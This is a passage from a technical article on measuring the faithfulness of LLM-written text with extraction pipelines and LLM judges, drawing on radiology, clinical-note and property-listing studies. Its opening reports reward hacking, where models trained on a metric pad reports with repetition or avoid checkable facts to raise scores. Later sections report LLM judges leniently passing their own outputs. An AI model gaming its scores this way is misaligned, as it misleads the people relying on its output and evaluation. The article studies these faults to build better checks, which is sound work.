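The pressure is greater when a model trains on the score, because it can learn to avoid facts that are easy to check, for example by calling a flat "spacious" instead of giving its area. If the score counts supported claims, the model can also raise it by repeating safe ones. The flat's listing makes seven claims about the hard fields, five of them correct. An extra paragraph repeating the bedrooms, rent and floor would raise its precision from 71 to 80 per cent without telling the reader anything new. Scoring by schema avoids this. Juraska and Walker even counted repeated slots as errors.

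Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of padding in radiology in *CheXalign*. They had a model called CheXagent write four reports for each chest X-ray and scored them against the radiologist's report with GREEN, an LLM-based metric. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring report to the lowest. With the training settings that gave the best GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

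The preferred reports in the training data were only 6.9 per cent longer than the rejected ones, so a slight bias in the score was apparently enough. To counteract this bias, Hein and colleagues divided the GREEN score by the report's length relative to the radiologist's, but only if the report was longer. A report twice as long as the radiologist's would lose half its score. They used this version to choose among the models already trained, and the best model's reports were 1.23 times the original length.

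They also ran the training with BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity that takes no account of medicine. They compared the results using F1 for the presence of conditions in the reports, which neither version had trained on. CheXagent's average F1 rose from 47.9 to 51.4 with GREEN and to 53.7 with BERTScore. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model had exploited GREEN's weaknesses more. A newer model did slightly better with GREEN, so BERTScore isn't generally the better choice. But they would have missed CheXagent's result if they had looked only at GREEN, which is a good reason to keep at least one measure out of training.

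The RadMatch team later tested padding directly on 200 reports. Repeating each report's text raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average but left RadMatch's error count unchanged for 94.5 per cent of the reports. Adding five generic statements of normal findings also hardly changed the error count, so training a model to minimise that count would do little to discourage such filler.

### A fixed text as the baseline

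A score is easier to interpret next to the score of a text written without knowledge of the case. For this comparison, *RadMatch* used a normal template, which is a report describing a healthy patient. It built one template for each collection from the collection's training reports and used it for every patient, whatever the scan showed.

The evaluation covered 13 CT models on up to four collections each, 41 combinations in all. In 38 of these, the model made significantly more clinically significant errors than the template. On the abdominal scans from the Merlin collection, the template had 5.34 such errors per report and the best model had 5.38. Only two models beat the template anywhere, both on the same set of chest scans. Chest X-ray models did somewhat better, beating the template in 6 of 30 combinations.

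The CT models lost mainly because they reported more false findings than real ones. The model Merlin, for instance, reported a hysterectomy in 86 per cent of the scans from its own collection where the radiologist had described a prostate.

The template is useless as a diagnosis because it misses nearly every disease. It scores well because missed and false findings count equally. If false findings count half as much as missed ones, 7 of the 41 combinations beat the template, and if they count a quarter as much, 13 do. Some of the "false" findings may also be real ones that the radiologist didn't mention. But for the best model to match the template on two of the collections, 43 and 69 per cent of its unsupported claims would have to be acceptable.

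The baseline also shows how hard a collection is. On one set of mostly normal chest X-rays, the best model made 0.37 significant errors per report, barely fewer than the template's 0.38. Baharoon and colleagues build this comparison into their scale, where a normal template scores 0 whenever the radiologist found something significant. A negative score means the weight of the false findings exceeds the credit for the correct ones.

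A letting agency could use as a baseline a fixed listing that gives the most common value for every field. If 70 per cent of its buildings have a lift, a language model that gets the lift right 70 per cent of the time may not be using the record at all. A stricter baseline is a set of standard sentences with values filled in from the database, such as "The flat has 2 bedrooms and the rent is €1,450 a month." This would make no errors in the hard fields, so a language model can at best equal it on faithfulness and is worth using only if people prefer its listings.

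## How the pipeline's own errors distort the score

Suppose the check reports a contradiction in the rent, with €1,540 from the listing and €1,450 in the record. The listing may be wrong, but the same verdict can also come from any other part of the pipeline:

| Where the error is | What happened | Is the listing at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The listing gives the rent as €1,540 | yes |
| Extractor | The listing gives €1,450, and the extractor swapped two digits | no |
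| Comparator | The listing gives "€1,540 including €90 for heating", and the rule ignored the heating | no |
| Source record | The rent was €1,540 when the model wrote the listing, and the agency changed the row before the check ran | no |

The supporting quotation shows at once that a digit was misread, and the schema's note on heating shows that the comparison was faulty. To recognise the last case, the agency needs the version of the database row that the writing model received, so it should store that version with each listing.

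*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) found errors from every stage of a pipeline that collects measurements of electro-optic materials from published papers. In an early audit, two of the seven records the pipeline had approved were defective. One had the wrong name for the measured property, and the other had a temperature taken from the unit of an electric field.

Testing each stage on correct input helps locate a fault. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) does this for a system that finds a target in an image of a dashboard by first cropping the image and then searching the crop. In 135 of 174 wrong results, the crop was good but the second stage failed even when given a perfect one. In another 15, each stage passed its own test but the combination still failed, probably because the crop was good enough to pass but cut off part of the target. A similar failure can occur in a listing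 check when the extractor correctly returns "two months' rent" but the comparator can't use it because it can't multiply.

### Errors that add up, cancel or hide a fault

A correct value is matched only if it is extracted correctly, compared correctly and recorded correctly in the source. If the extractor misreads 2 per cent of values, the comparator wrongly rejects 1 per cent and 2 per cent of the source values are wrong, then 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 95 per cent, of correct values are matched. The pipeline wrongly flags the other 5 per cent, which is nearly the sum of the three error rates. Hand checks have found extraction error rates of the order of 2 per cent for copied facts. Source values taken from clinicians' notes can have much higher error rates.

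If the listing states a wrong value, a misreading by the extractor hides the fault only when it happens to produce the recorded value. For example, if the listing wrongly gives €1,540 and the extractor reads €1,640, the comparator still correctly reports a contradiction. Misreading a wrong amount as the recorded one is unlikely unless the extractor silently corrects it, but in a yes/no field, swapping a wrong answer always produces the recorded one. If the listing falsely says "with a lift" and the extractor reads "no lift", the comparator reports a match.

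Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose the record allows pets "by arrangement" and the listing has "Pets may be possible". The extractor wrongly records this as "welcome", but the comparator's alias table wrongly treats "welcome" and "by arrangement" as the same. The field is marked as a match, which is the correct result. If someone then corrects only the alias table, the same listing gets a false contradiction, and the correction looks like a mistake.

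### From the reported rate to the true one

Over many texts, missed faults lower the reported error rate and false alarms raise it. Let *e* be the true share of wrong values and *r* the share that the pipeline flags. Sensitivity now means the share of wrong values that it flags, and specificity the share of correct values that it passes. Then

r = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

If 5 per cent of values are wrong, the pipeline catches 90 per cent of them and it passes 95 per cent of the correct ones, it reports 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or 9.25 per cent. More than half of its flags are false alarms. Solving the equation for *e* gives the correction that Zabaleta and Lin applied to accepted descriptions, here with errors rather than matches as the positive cases:

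e = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, which matches the true rate. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests.

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the size and direction of the distortion depend on how common errors are:

| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
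|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 60% | 56% | 4% |

At a true error rate of one third, the misses and false alarms cancel exactly, although many individual verdicts are still wrong. The first two rows matter more in practice, because current models seldom get a third of their facts wrong. When a writing model cuts its true error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, the reported rate falls by only a little more than a third.

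False alarms distort the share of error-free texts even more. If a listing has 20 fields and the pipeline judges each with 98 per cent accuracy, a faultless listing has a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of a clean result. For 95 per cent of faultless listings to come out clean, the pipeline would need 99.7 per cent accuracy on each field. Both figures assume independent errors. Without that assumption, 98 per cent accuracy on each field can give anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent clean results, depending on how the errors are spread across listings.

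An agency can reduce this effect by ranking listings for review instead of sorting them into clean and faulty. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes a method that finance and insurance companies use for this. A model gives each extracted field a trust score from 0 to 1, and one part of the document's score is the harmonic mean of these scores, which a single low value reduces sharply. With nineteen fields at 0.98 and one at 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.94 and the harmonic mean is 0.68. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed the method.

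### How certain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity come from a sample that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, it is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + e² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

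where *n* is the number of values that only the pipeline has checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong values in the labelled sample. (Their paper counts correct answers as the positive cases, so its sensitivity is the specificity here.) The 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction, and they add small adjustments for small samples.

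When errors are rare, the middle term dominates, because a slight mistake about the false-alarm rate affects nearly every value. Suppose people label 1,000 random values, of which 50 are wrong, and the pipeline checks 10,000 more. With the rates from the example, three ways of estimating the 5 per cent compare as follows:

| Method | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| Corrected pipeline rate | 5% ± 1.8 points |
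| The 1,000 human labels alone | 5% ± 1.4 points |
| PPI++, which combines the two | 5% ± 1.1 points |

The corrected rate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, where none of seven judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

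PPI++ starts from the error rate in the human labels. It adds a fraction of the difference between the pipeline's flag rates on the unlabelled and the labelled values, and chooses the fraction that minimises the variance of the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this method with the older correction and with a third, similarly efficient one. For an agency with a thousand labels, the pipeline makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but its main use is to find the listings that need repair.

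### When the correction fails

The formula can fail even when the judge does better than guessing. If the reported rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the result is negative, and analysts usually set it to zero. If the judge flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct. This happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions.

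That study also mixed units, measuring sensitivity by pattern of fault but counting faults by conversation turn, so its corrected figures are only rough orders of magnitude. For the same reason, a sensitivity measured on single values can't correct the share of listings with at least one error.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the labelled sample and the new texts have different shares of errors, provided the judge's error rates on correct values and on wrong values are the same in both. This condition is demanding because a new writing model may make different kinds of mistakes. PPI++ is less flexible, since its labels must come from the kind of text under test.

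In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) had models turn small knowledge graphs, which are sets of subject-relation-object facts, into sentences. One author checked the texts that two models had written for the same 110 graphs. The two were T5-large, an older model the team had trained for the task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large recent model prompted with three examples. Two LLM judges answered the same three questions about each text, on unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations.

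| Writer and judge | Faulty texts found by people | Texts flagged by the judge | Flagged correctly | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 21 | 11 | 88% | 0.56 |
| T5-large, GLM-5.3-Flash | 14 | 14 | 11 | 95% | 0.75 |
| Nemotron, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 | 6 | 1 | 88% | 0.07 |
| Nemotron, GLM-5.3-Flash | 9 | 2 | 0 | 90% | −0.03 |

DeepSeek's judgements matched people's on 97 of the 110 texts from each writer, but kappa fell from moderate for one writer to chance level for another. When faults are rare, raw agreement is high for any judge that seldom flags a text. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched people's judgements on 92 per cent of Nemotron's texts, more than either real judge did.

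The rarity of faulty texts explains only a small part of the fall in kappa, since people found 9 from Nemotron and 14 from T5. If the judges had kept the sensitivity and specificity they showed on T5, kappa on Nemotron's texts would have been about 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.71 for GLM. The main difference was the kind of fault. DeepSeek caught all ten of T5's garbled names and reversed relations, and GLM caught eight. All of Nemotron's faults were plausible elaborations that the graph did not support. Three of T5's faults were also of this kind, and the judges flagged one of the twelve.

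Correcting for sensitivity and specificity makes the estimates of Nemotron's error rate less accurate. DeepSeek's sensitivity on T5 was 79 per cent and its specificity 90 per cent. With those rates, its 6 flags in Nemotron's 110 texts give a corrected error rate of −7 per cent, and GLM's 2 flags also give a negative rate. Setting both estimates to zero would imply that Nemotron's texts had no faults, but people found a fault in 8 per cent of them.

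The counts are small, and the author who settled disputed cases could see the judges' explanations, which may have raised the agreement. The judges did much better on omissions. They checked each fact in the graph separately. Of the 11 T5 texts with a missing fact, DeepSeek found 10 and GLM found 9. Both also found the only such text from Nemotron.

Comparisons between two writing models are especially easy to distort. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures how well a judge works on each model's answers using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing, and a J of 1 means it is perfect. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was only 0.09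 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

Using labels for each model's own answers avoided that confident mistake. PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but about three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and J did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. Fiedler therefore treats a similar J for both models as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. A letting agency comparing two writing models would need to label listings from both.

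### Reading the fields back from corrected text

A high match rate is just as hard to interpret if nobody has tested the stages separately. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) started from 1,190 patient records with 11 fields each, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. An LLM wrote a clinical narrative from each record, compared it with the record, and corrected any missing or contradictory values. An LLM then read the corrected narrative and extracted the fields as numerical codes. To count as a match, categories had to be identical and numbers had to be within 0.5.

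On average, 94.61 per cent of the fields matched. This score is for the corrected narratives, not the first drafts. The other 5.39 per cent may be errors that the correction missed or introduced, misreadings by the extractor, or faults in the conversion to codes. If the extractor caused every mismatch, the narratives were entirely faithful. But it may also have hidden some errors by filling in likely values, in which case the narratives were less faithful than the score suggests.

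All 11 fields matched in 539 records, and another 596 scored at least 90 per cent, which means exactly one of the 11 fields was mismatched. Independent errors at the same average rate would have produced about 650 perfect records and about 400 with one mismatch. The actual results had more single mismatches and fewer multiple ones, which suggests that one field, or a small group of fields, failed regularly.

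The chest pain field may be a source of error. Its categories are, in order, typical angina, atypical angina, non-anginal pain and no symptoms, but a sample narrative describes "type 4" as typical angina. An extractor that relied on the words would return the first category and produce a mismatch, while one that copied the 4 would produce a match even though the description was wrong. Match rates for each field and a hand check of perhaps 50 narratives would show which of these happened.

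### Errors that related models share

If the same model writes, extracts and compares, it may make the same mistake more than once. The extractor isn't given the record, so the greater risk is that the writer and the comparator both misinterpret it. For example, if the record gives a date as 1/2/2027, meaning 1 February, the writer may turn it into "2 January", and a comparator based on the same model may make the same mistake and report a match. A fixed rule for dates would detect the contradiction, which is another reason to compare hard fields by rule.

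Models from different companies share mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To convert this into a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use

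n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three judges, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. Ten verdicts from five small open models, each with two prompts, had an effective number of about 3.5. A more varied panel is not necessarily more accurate. Adding the five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strongest judges together.

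These judges chose between whole responses, so the correlation may be different for field checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of judge. Possible reasons include shared training, unstated conventions in the rubric, and disagreement among the human raters. If three models all reject the same floor area, it is worth checking whether the schema says to count the balcony before assuming they are right.

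### Do judges favour their own texts?

A judge may also be more lenient with text it wrote itself. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then each rank all eight answers to every question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and all eight judges favoured their own. The writers' names were hidden, and revealing them reduced the effect by only 0.09 positions.

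Comparing verdicts on the same answer shows that the judge doesn't favor its own answers just because they are better. But a model that gives a certain fact heavy weight will include it in its answer and reward it in the ranking, so part of the preference may come from applying the same criteria to both tasks.

Ranking whole answers leaves more room for taste than checking a field. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to field checks by using yes/no criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. It compares how often judges wrongly passed their own texts on criteria those texts had failed with how often they did so for texts by unrelated models. On instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of 12 judges were more lenient with their own texts,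 but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On code, most judges clearly favoured their own output. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but such mistakes were rare, since 97 per cent of all its verdicts were right.

A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than asking about all criteria together, so splitting the check into fields does not by itself prevent bias.

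Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what earlier studies measured as a judge's preference for its own answers was uncertainty. When a model gets a question wrong, the question is often hard for it, so it is also likely to misjudge answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the preference changed. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On one reading test, a small Qwen model had favoured its own wrong answers 30 per cent of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more often.

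Self-preference also varies with the model and the aspect of the text being scored. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to separate self-preference from real quality in nine older models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own texts and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, most of all on faithfulness.

The effect may be small for a listing check. Suppose two writing models each get 10 per cent of soft fields wrong, and one of them is also the judge. If it misses 15 per cent of its own errors and 10 per cent of the other model's, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct fields, it will report error rates of 13.0 per cent for itself and 13.5 per cent for the other model. Half a point matters only in a close comparison, where a judge unrelated to either writer is safer. Hiding the writers' names is still sensible.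 In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple found that labels attached to otherwise identical summaries changed judges' verdicts and explanations.

### Validating the pipeline

The agency should test each stage separately before relying on the combined score. To test the extractor, people fill in the schema for a sample of listings without seeing the record or the model's answers. To test the comparator, the agency runs it on these hand-made forms, and people judge independently whether each value agrees with the record. The whole pipeline then runs on the same listings to expose faults in the hand-over between stages. If the record came from free text, someone also has to check a sample of its entries against the original text. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the answer keys of every public structured-extraction dataset they examined.

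A random sample of listings contains few errors, so it gives a much better estimate of the pipeline's specificity than of its sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the agency can plant errors in copies of checked listings, one per copy. The planted errors should cover every field and every type of error, including deleted facts, invented details and tentative claims restated as certain. If the pipeline catches 45 of 50 planted errors, its sensitivity is probably between 79 and 96 per cent.

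Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *FLAWS* (2025) used GPT-5 to insert errors into scientific papers, then filtered some out, mostly because they were too easy to find. The agency should therefore add every real error its staff or customers report, and calculate sensitivity separately for planted and real errors.

It should also calculate the rates separately for each field, or at least for groups of similar fields, since a good average can hide one unreliable field. For the overall error rate, it should correct each group separately, then weight the results by the number of values in each group. Soft fields need their own labels for each writing model, because a new model's faults are most likely to differ there.

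Errors cluster within listings, so 20 fields from one listing provide less evidence than 20 fields from different ones. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine it with the correction for sensitivity and specificity. GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87 per cent and its specificity 97 per cent. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers at random with replacement, calculated the reported rate for all their pairs, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the labelled sample, and used them to correct the rate. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. For the agency, each draw would be a property with every listing written from its record.

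All these measurements apply to one combination of model, prompt, schema and comparison rules. The agency should therefore fix the exact model version, since a provider may change the model behind a general name, and store the version with every score. After any change, even one that looks like an improvement, it can rerun the labelled listings without new human work, as Fiedler points out for a change of judge. When the pipeline in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* also read images of the pages, the share of known values that it found rose from 37 to 43 per cent, but the share of its values that were correct fell from 46 to 38 per cent.

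## Two stages compared with a single judge prompt

Each stage of the pipeline adds its own errors and needs its own tests. A single judge prompt does the whole check in one call, which avoids most of that work.

### The case for each design

With separate stages, people can trace a low score to its cause. *RadMatch* stores every finding it extracts, the reason for each match and the model's reasoning behind each grade. For one chest CT, it counted four significant errors, including a catheter that the generated report described but the radiologist's report did not mention. A radiologist who thinks the catheter was there can find that entry and overrule it. If a single call returned only "4 errors", the radiologist would have to read both reports again.

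Splitting the task into stages also lets a program handle the steps that follow fixed rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on legal questions by comparing a language model that answered the whole question with one that only filled in a set of fields, from which a rule engine worked out the answer. On 94 questions about hearsay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 77 per cent correctly on its own and 90 per cent with the rule engine.

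The main argument for a single call is that the model reads the generated text and the source record together. An extracted value can be correct and still leave out something important. Suppose a listing says, "The deposit is two months' rent, waived for students." The extractor enters "two months' rent", the comparator reports a match, and neither step checks the waiver. The second pass for leftover claims may miss it too, since the deposit field already seems to cover that sentence. A model that reads the listing beside the record can notice that the record doesn't mention a waiver. The six-slot frame in *The Warrant Gap* lost accuracy in a similar way.

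*DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) tested six open models on extracting 21 characteristics of digital twins (computer models of physical systems) from research papers. Dividing the characteristics into six groups and retrieving passages for each group lowered accuracy by an average of 18.5 per cent compared with giving the model the whole paper. The larger models lost the most accuracy, probably because they answered "Not in Document" when the retrieved passages lacked a fact. The retrieval may therefore have done more harm than the grouping, and an agency can avoid retrieval by sending the whole listing in every call.

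More calls also cost more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a separate call for each criterion cost 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as one call for the whole rubric, depending on the model and on whether the provider discounted repeated text. Accuracy changed significantly in only 2 of 27 comparisons.

For a property listing, two stages can cost almost the same as a single judge prompt. The source record already exists, one call extracts all the fields, and a program compares the hard ones, so both designs need one model call per listing. The two-stage design becomes more expensive when a model also has to extract the source facts or compare the values.

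### Radiology reports: one model, with and without stages

*RadMatch* compared the two designs using the same open model, Gemma 4 31B. In the single-call version, the model received both reports and returned the number of clinically significant errors. The table gives Kendall's tau with radiologists' error counts. Like RadPref, ReXVal and RadEvalExpert are collections of chest X-ray reports.

| Reports | Errors counted by radiologists | Single call | *RadMatch* |
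|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | all | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadEvalExpert | significant | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RadPref | all | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CT | significant | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| CT | all | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The first four differences are small, but in the last row the single call was clearly better (95 per cent interval for the difference, 0.08 to 0.21). Splitting the evaluation into findings therefore did not by itself improve agreement with radiologists.

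The last row also shows a weakness of the single call, which apparently counted errors of every kind even though its prompt asked only for significant ones. On the CT reports it counted an average of 2.40 errors per report, while the radiologists counted 2.64 in total and only 0.77 significant ones. The single call's count correlated about as well with the insignificant errors (tau 0.46) as with the significant ones (0.42). *RadMatch*'s count of significant errors averaged 1.15 per report and correlated less with the insignificant errors (0.17) than with the significant ones (0.45).

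Kendall's tau compares only rankings, so a judge can score well even if its counts are three times too high. Such an error hardly matters when an agency is choosing between two prompts for generating listings, but it does when the agency needs to know how many serious errors its listings contain. The staged count isn't always closer to the human one. On RadEvalExpert, radiologists counted 3.94 significant errors per report, compared with 3.43 for the single call and 2.18 for the staged method, *RadMatch*.

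The wording and output of the single prompt also matter. CRIMSON extracts, matches and weights findings in one call, and with the same Gemma model its tau was only 0.61 on ReXVal and 0.18 on RadEvalExpert. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) also had good results with a simple prompt in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*. Their metric, VERT, asks a model for error counts and an overall accuracy score. With GPT-4.1 mini, its tau with experts' overall ratings of reports from several kinds of scan was 0.45. CRIMSON reached 0.22, and RadFact, which splits both reports into short phrases and checks each one, reached 0.31.

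The best output depended on what the experts had measured. On chest X-ray reports for which radiologists had counted errors, the total number of errors listed by GREEN's prompt had a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.37 for VERT's overall score. On the reports with overall ratings, the tau for GREEN's error total was only 0.20.

### Clinical notes: listing and checking in one call

Fox and colleagues also compared their fact-by-fact pipeline with the optimiser's prompt, which lists and checks facts in a single call. With enough room to reason, the model gave most of the complete notes 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored below 10.

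| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | the missing fact, its importance and a quotation | a score below 10 |

The prompt's detection figures come from majority votes over three runs. Single runs caught 38.6 to 41.0 per cent of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2 to 9.8 per cent of the clean ones.

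The pipeline cost about ten times as much as the single judge prompt when each consultation had one note, and about three times as much when several notes shared one list of facts. Auditing the facts and grading their importance accounted for 71 per cent of the pipeline's cost. An agency with a database and a fixed schema would not need to pay for that step again with every listing.

Fox and colleagues could not adjust the judge prompt to match the pipeline's low false-alarm rate. Most of the notes the prompt flagged had scored exactly 9. Changing the threshold to let those notes pass reduced detection to 14.3 per cent, with 0.9 per cent false alarms.

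The threshold also failed on 261 notes from commercial products. The prompt flagged 85.1 per cent of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2 per cent of those in which reviewers had confirmed no error. The pipeline flagged 51.7 and 22.4 per cent respectively. After Fox and colleagues set a new threshold for the prompt, it flagged 32.2 per cent of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2 per cent of those with no confirmed error. They did not readjust the pipeline, so its best performance on real notes is unknown. Its flags were still informative, because in 34 of the 45 notes with a verified omission that it flagged, it identified that same omission, judging by shared words.

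### Why the two studies don't conflict

A model can list facts and check them in a single call. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with four single-call prompts. The judge decided whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support another answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. One prompt asked for an overall judgement, one for a list of the claims in the answer, one for a list of the claims in the reference, and one for both lists.

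On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, half the answers were incomplete. GPT-4.1 was right 72 per cent of the time with the overall prompt, 57 per cent when it listed the answer's claims and 93 per cent when it listed the reference's claims. Listing the reference's claims used 28 per cent more tokens than the overall prompt. On common misconceptions, where the error is in the answer itself, listing the answer's claims worked slightly better than the overall prompt for all four models.

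Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by keeping only half of the reference's short answers. This explains part of the gain, because a judge that checks for each of the reference's claims tests for almost exactly that kind of omission. Zhang also labelled 60 cases by hand with a looser standard, and on those the prompt that listed the answer's claims did better than the overall prompt.

Listing the evidence in a separate call does not guarantee a better verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge listed the evidence for and against a claim in one call and gave its verdict in another. This removed 17 verdicts in which the judge had picked a side despite conflicting evidence, but it added 11 false reports of a conflict.

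The evidence from the clinical notes is less clear. With the same room to reason, a plain prompt without the listing instruction was just as good as one with it at scoring a flawed note below its clean version (0.670 compared with 0.669). The optimiser's prompt was useful in practice because it gave nearly all clean notes the same top score, but Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would too. Even with a ready-made list of facts and long reasoning, a single call reached 0.699, below the 0.79 the pipeline reached with separate verdicts.

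Single judges are much better at finding additions than omissions. Of the errors radiologists logged in the CT reports, 57 per cent were invented findings and only 9 per cent were omissions, which may explain why the single call had less trouble in radiology.

A single call can return a list and a verdict on each fact, but its overall verdict may not be based on them. Zhang's prompts asked for the overall verdict before the list, so the list may only justify what the model had already decided. In a staged pipeline, a program calculates the score from the stored verdicts, so the score can't contradict them. The program can also check each step before the next begins. *RadMatch*, for example, repeats the matching step if any finding is unaccounted for.

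### Stronger models and longer reasoning

*RadMatch* tested its pipeline with eight models. Six of them, including the open Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B and the proprietary Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached a tau of 0.79 to 0.82 on ReXVal. Their scores were similarly close on the other two chest X-ray collections. On significant CT errors, these six and a lighter Qwen model ranged from 0.40 to 0.48. The newest proprietary model had no clear advantage over the best open ones.

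The small MedGemma 1.5 4B did much worse, with a tau of 0.17 on the CT reports. Its matching output often failed the format checks, which left many findings unmatched, and it counted 11 errors per CT report, compared with two or three for the other models. A staged design therefore needs a model that reliably follows its formats, but a stronger model than that seems to add little.

The team ran the single-call version only with Gemma, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would separate significant from insignificant errors better. In other studies, stronger or different models reduced the advantage of using stages. When *Confidently Wrong* replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.7, the rule engine's gain on hearsay fell from 14 percentage points to 3, because the model alone did better and the combination did slightly worse. On questions about a court's jurisdiction over a defendant, the gain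 was 6 points with either model. On the clinical notes, a single call to a Gemini model caught 16.5 per cent of the notes with an omission, while the pipeline with the same judge caught 22.1 per cent, both with a false alarm rate of 2.1 per cent. The gap between the pipeline and the original single judges was much larger.

Longer reasoning helps some prompts and harms others. It made the optimiser's prompt usable on clinical notes, but hardly helped a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples. When Bologna and colleagues ran GREEN's prompt with Claude Opus, tau fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high effort, while with GPT-5.6 Luna it rose from 0.35 to 0.37. In *RadMatch*, Gemma's thinking mode raised tau on ReXVal by 0.004, well within the margin of error, and scoring each pair of reports took almost eight times as long.

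Without thinking mode, *RadMatch* took 7 to 13 seconds per pair of chest X-ray reports and 50 seconds per pair of CT reports on two consumer graphics cards. Extraction took 35 of those 50 seconds. Processing 32 pairs in parallel reduced the average to 0.6 seconds per pair on ReXVal and 4 seconds on the CT reports, so all 300 CT pairs took about 20 minutes. These times are short enough for an overnight check of a large collection, but they matter more if an agent is waiting to publish one listing.

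### Which design to choose

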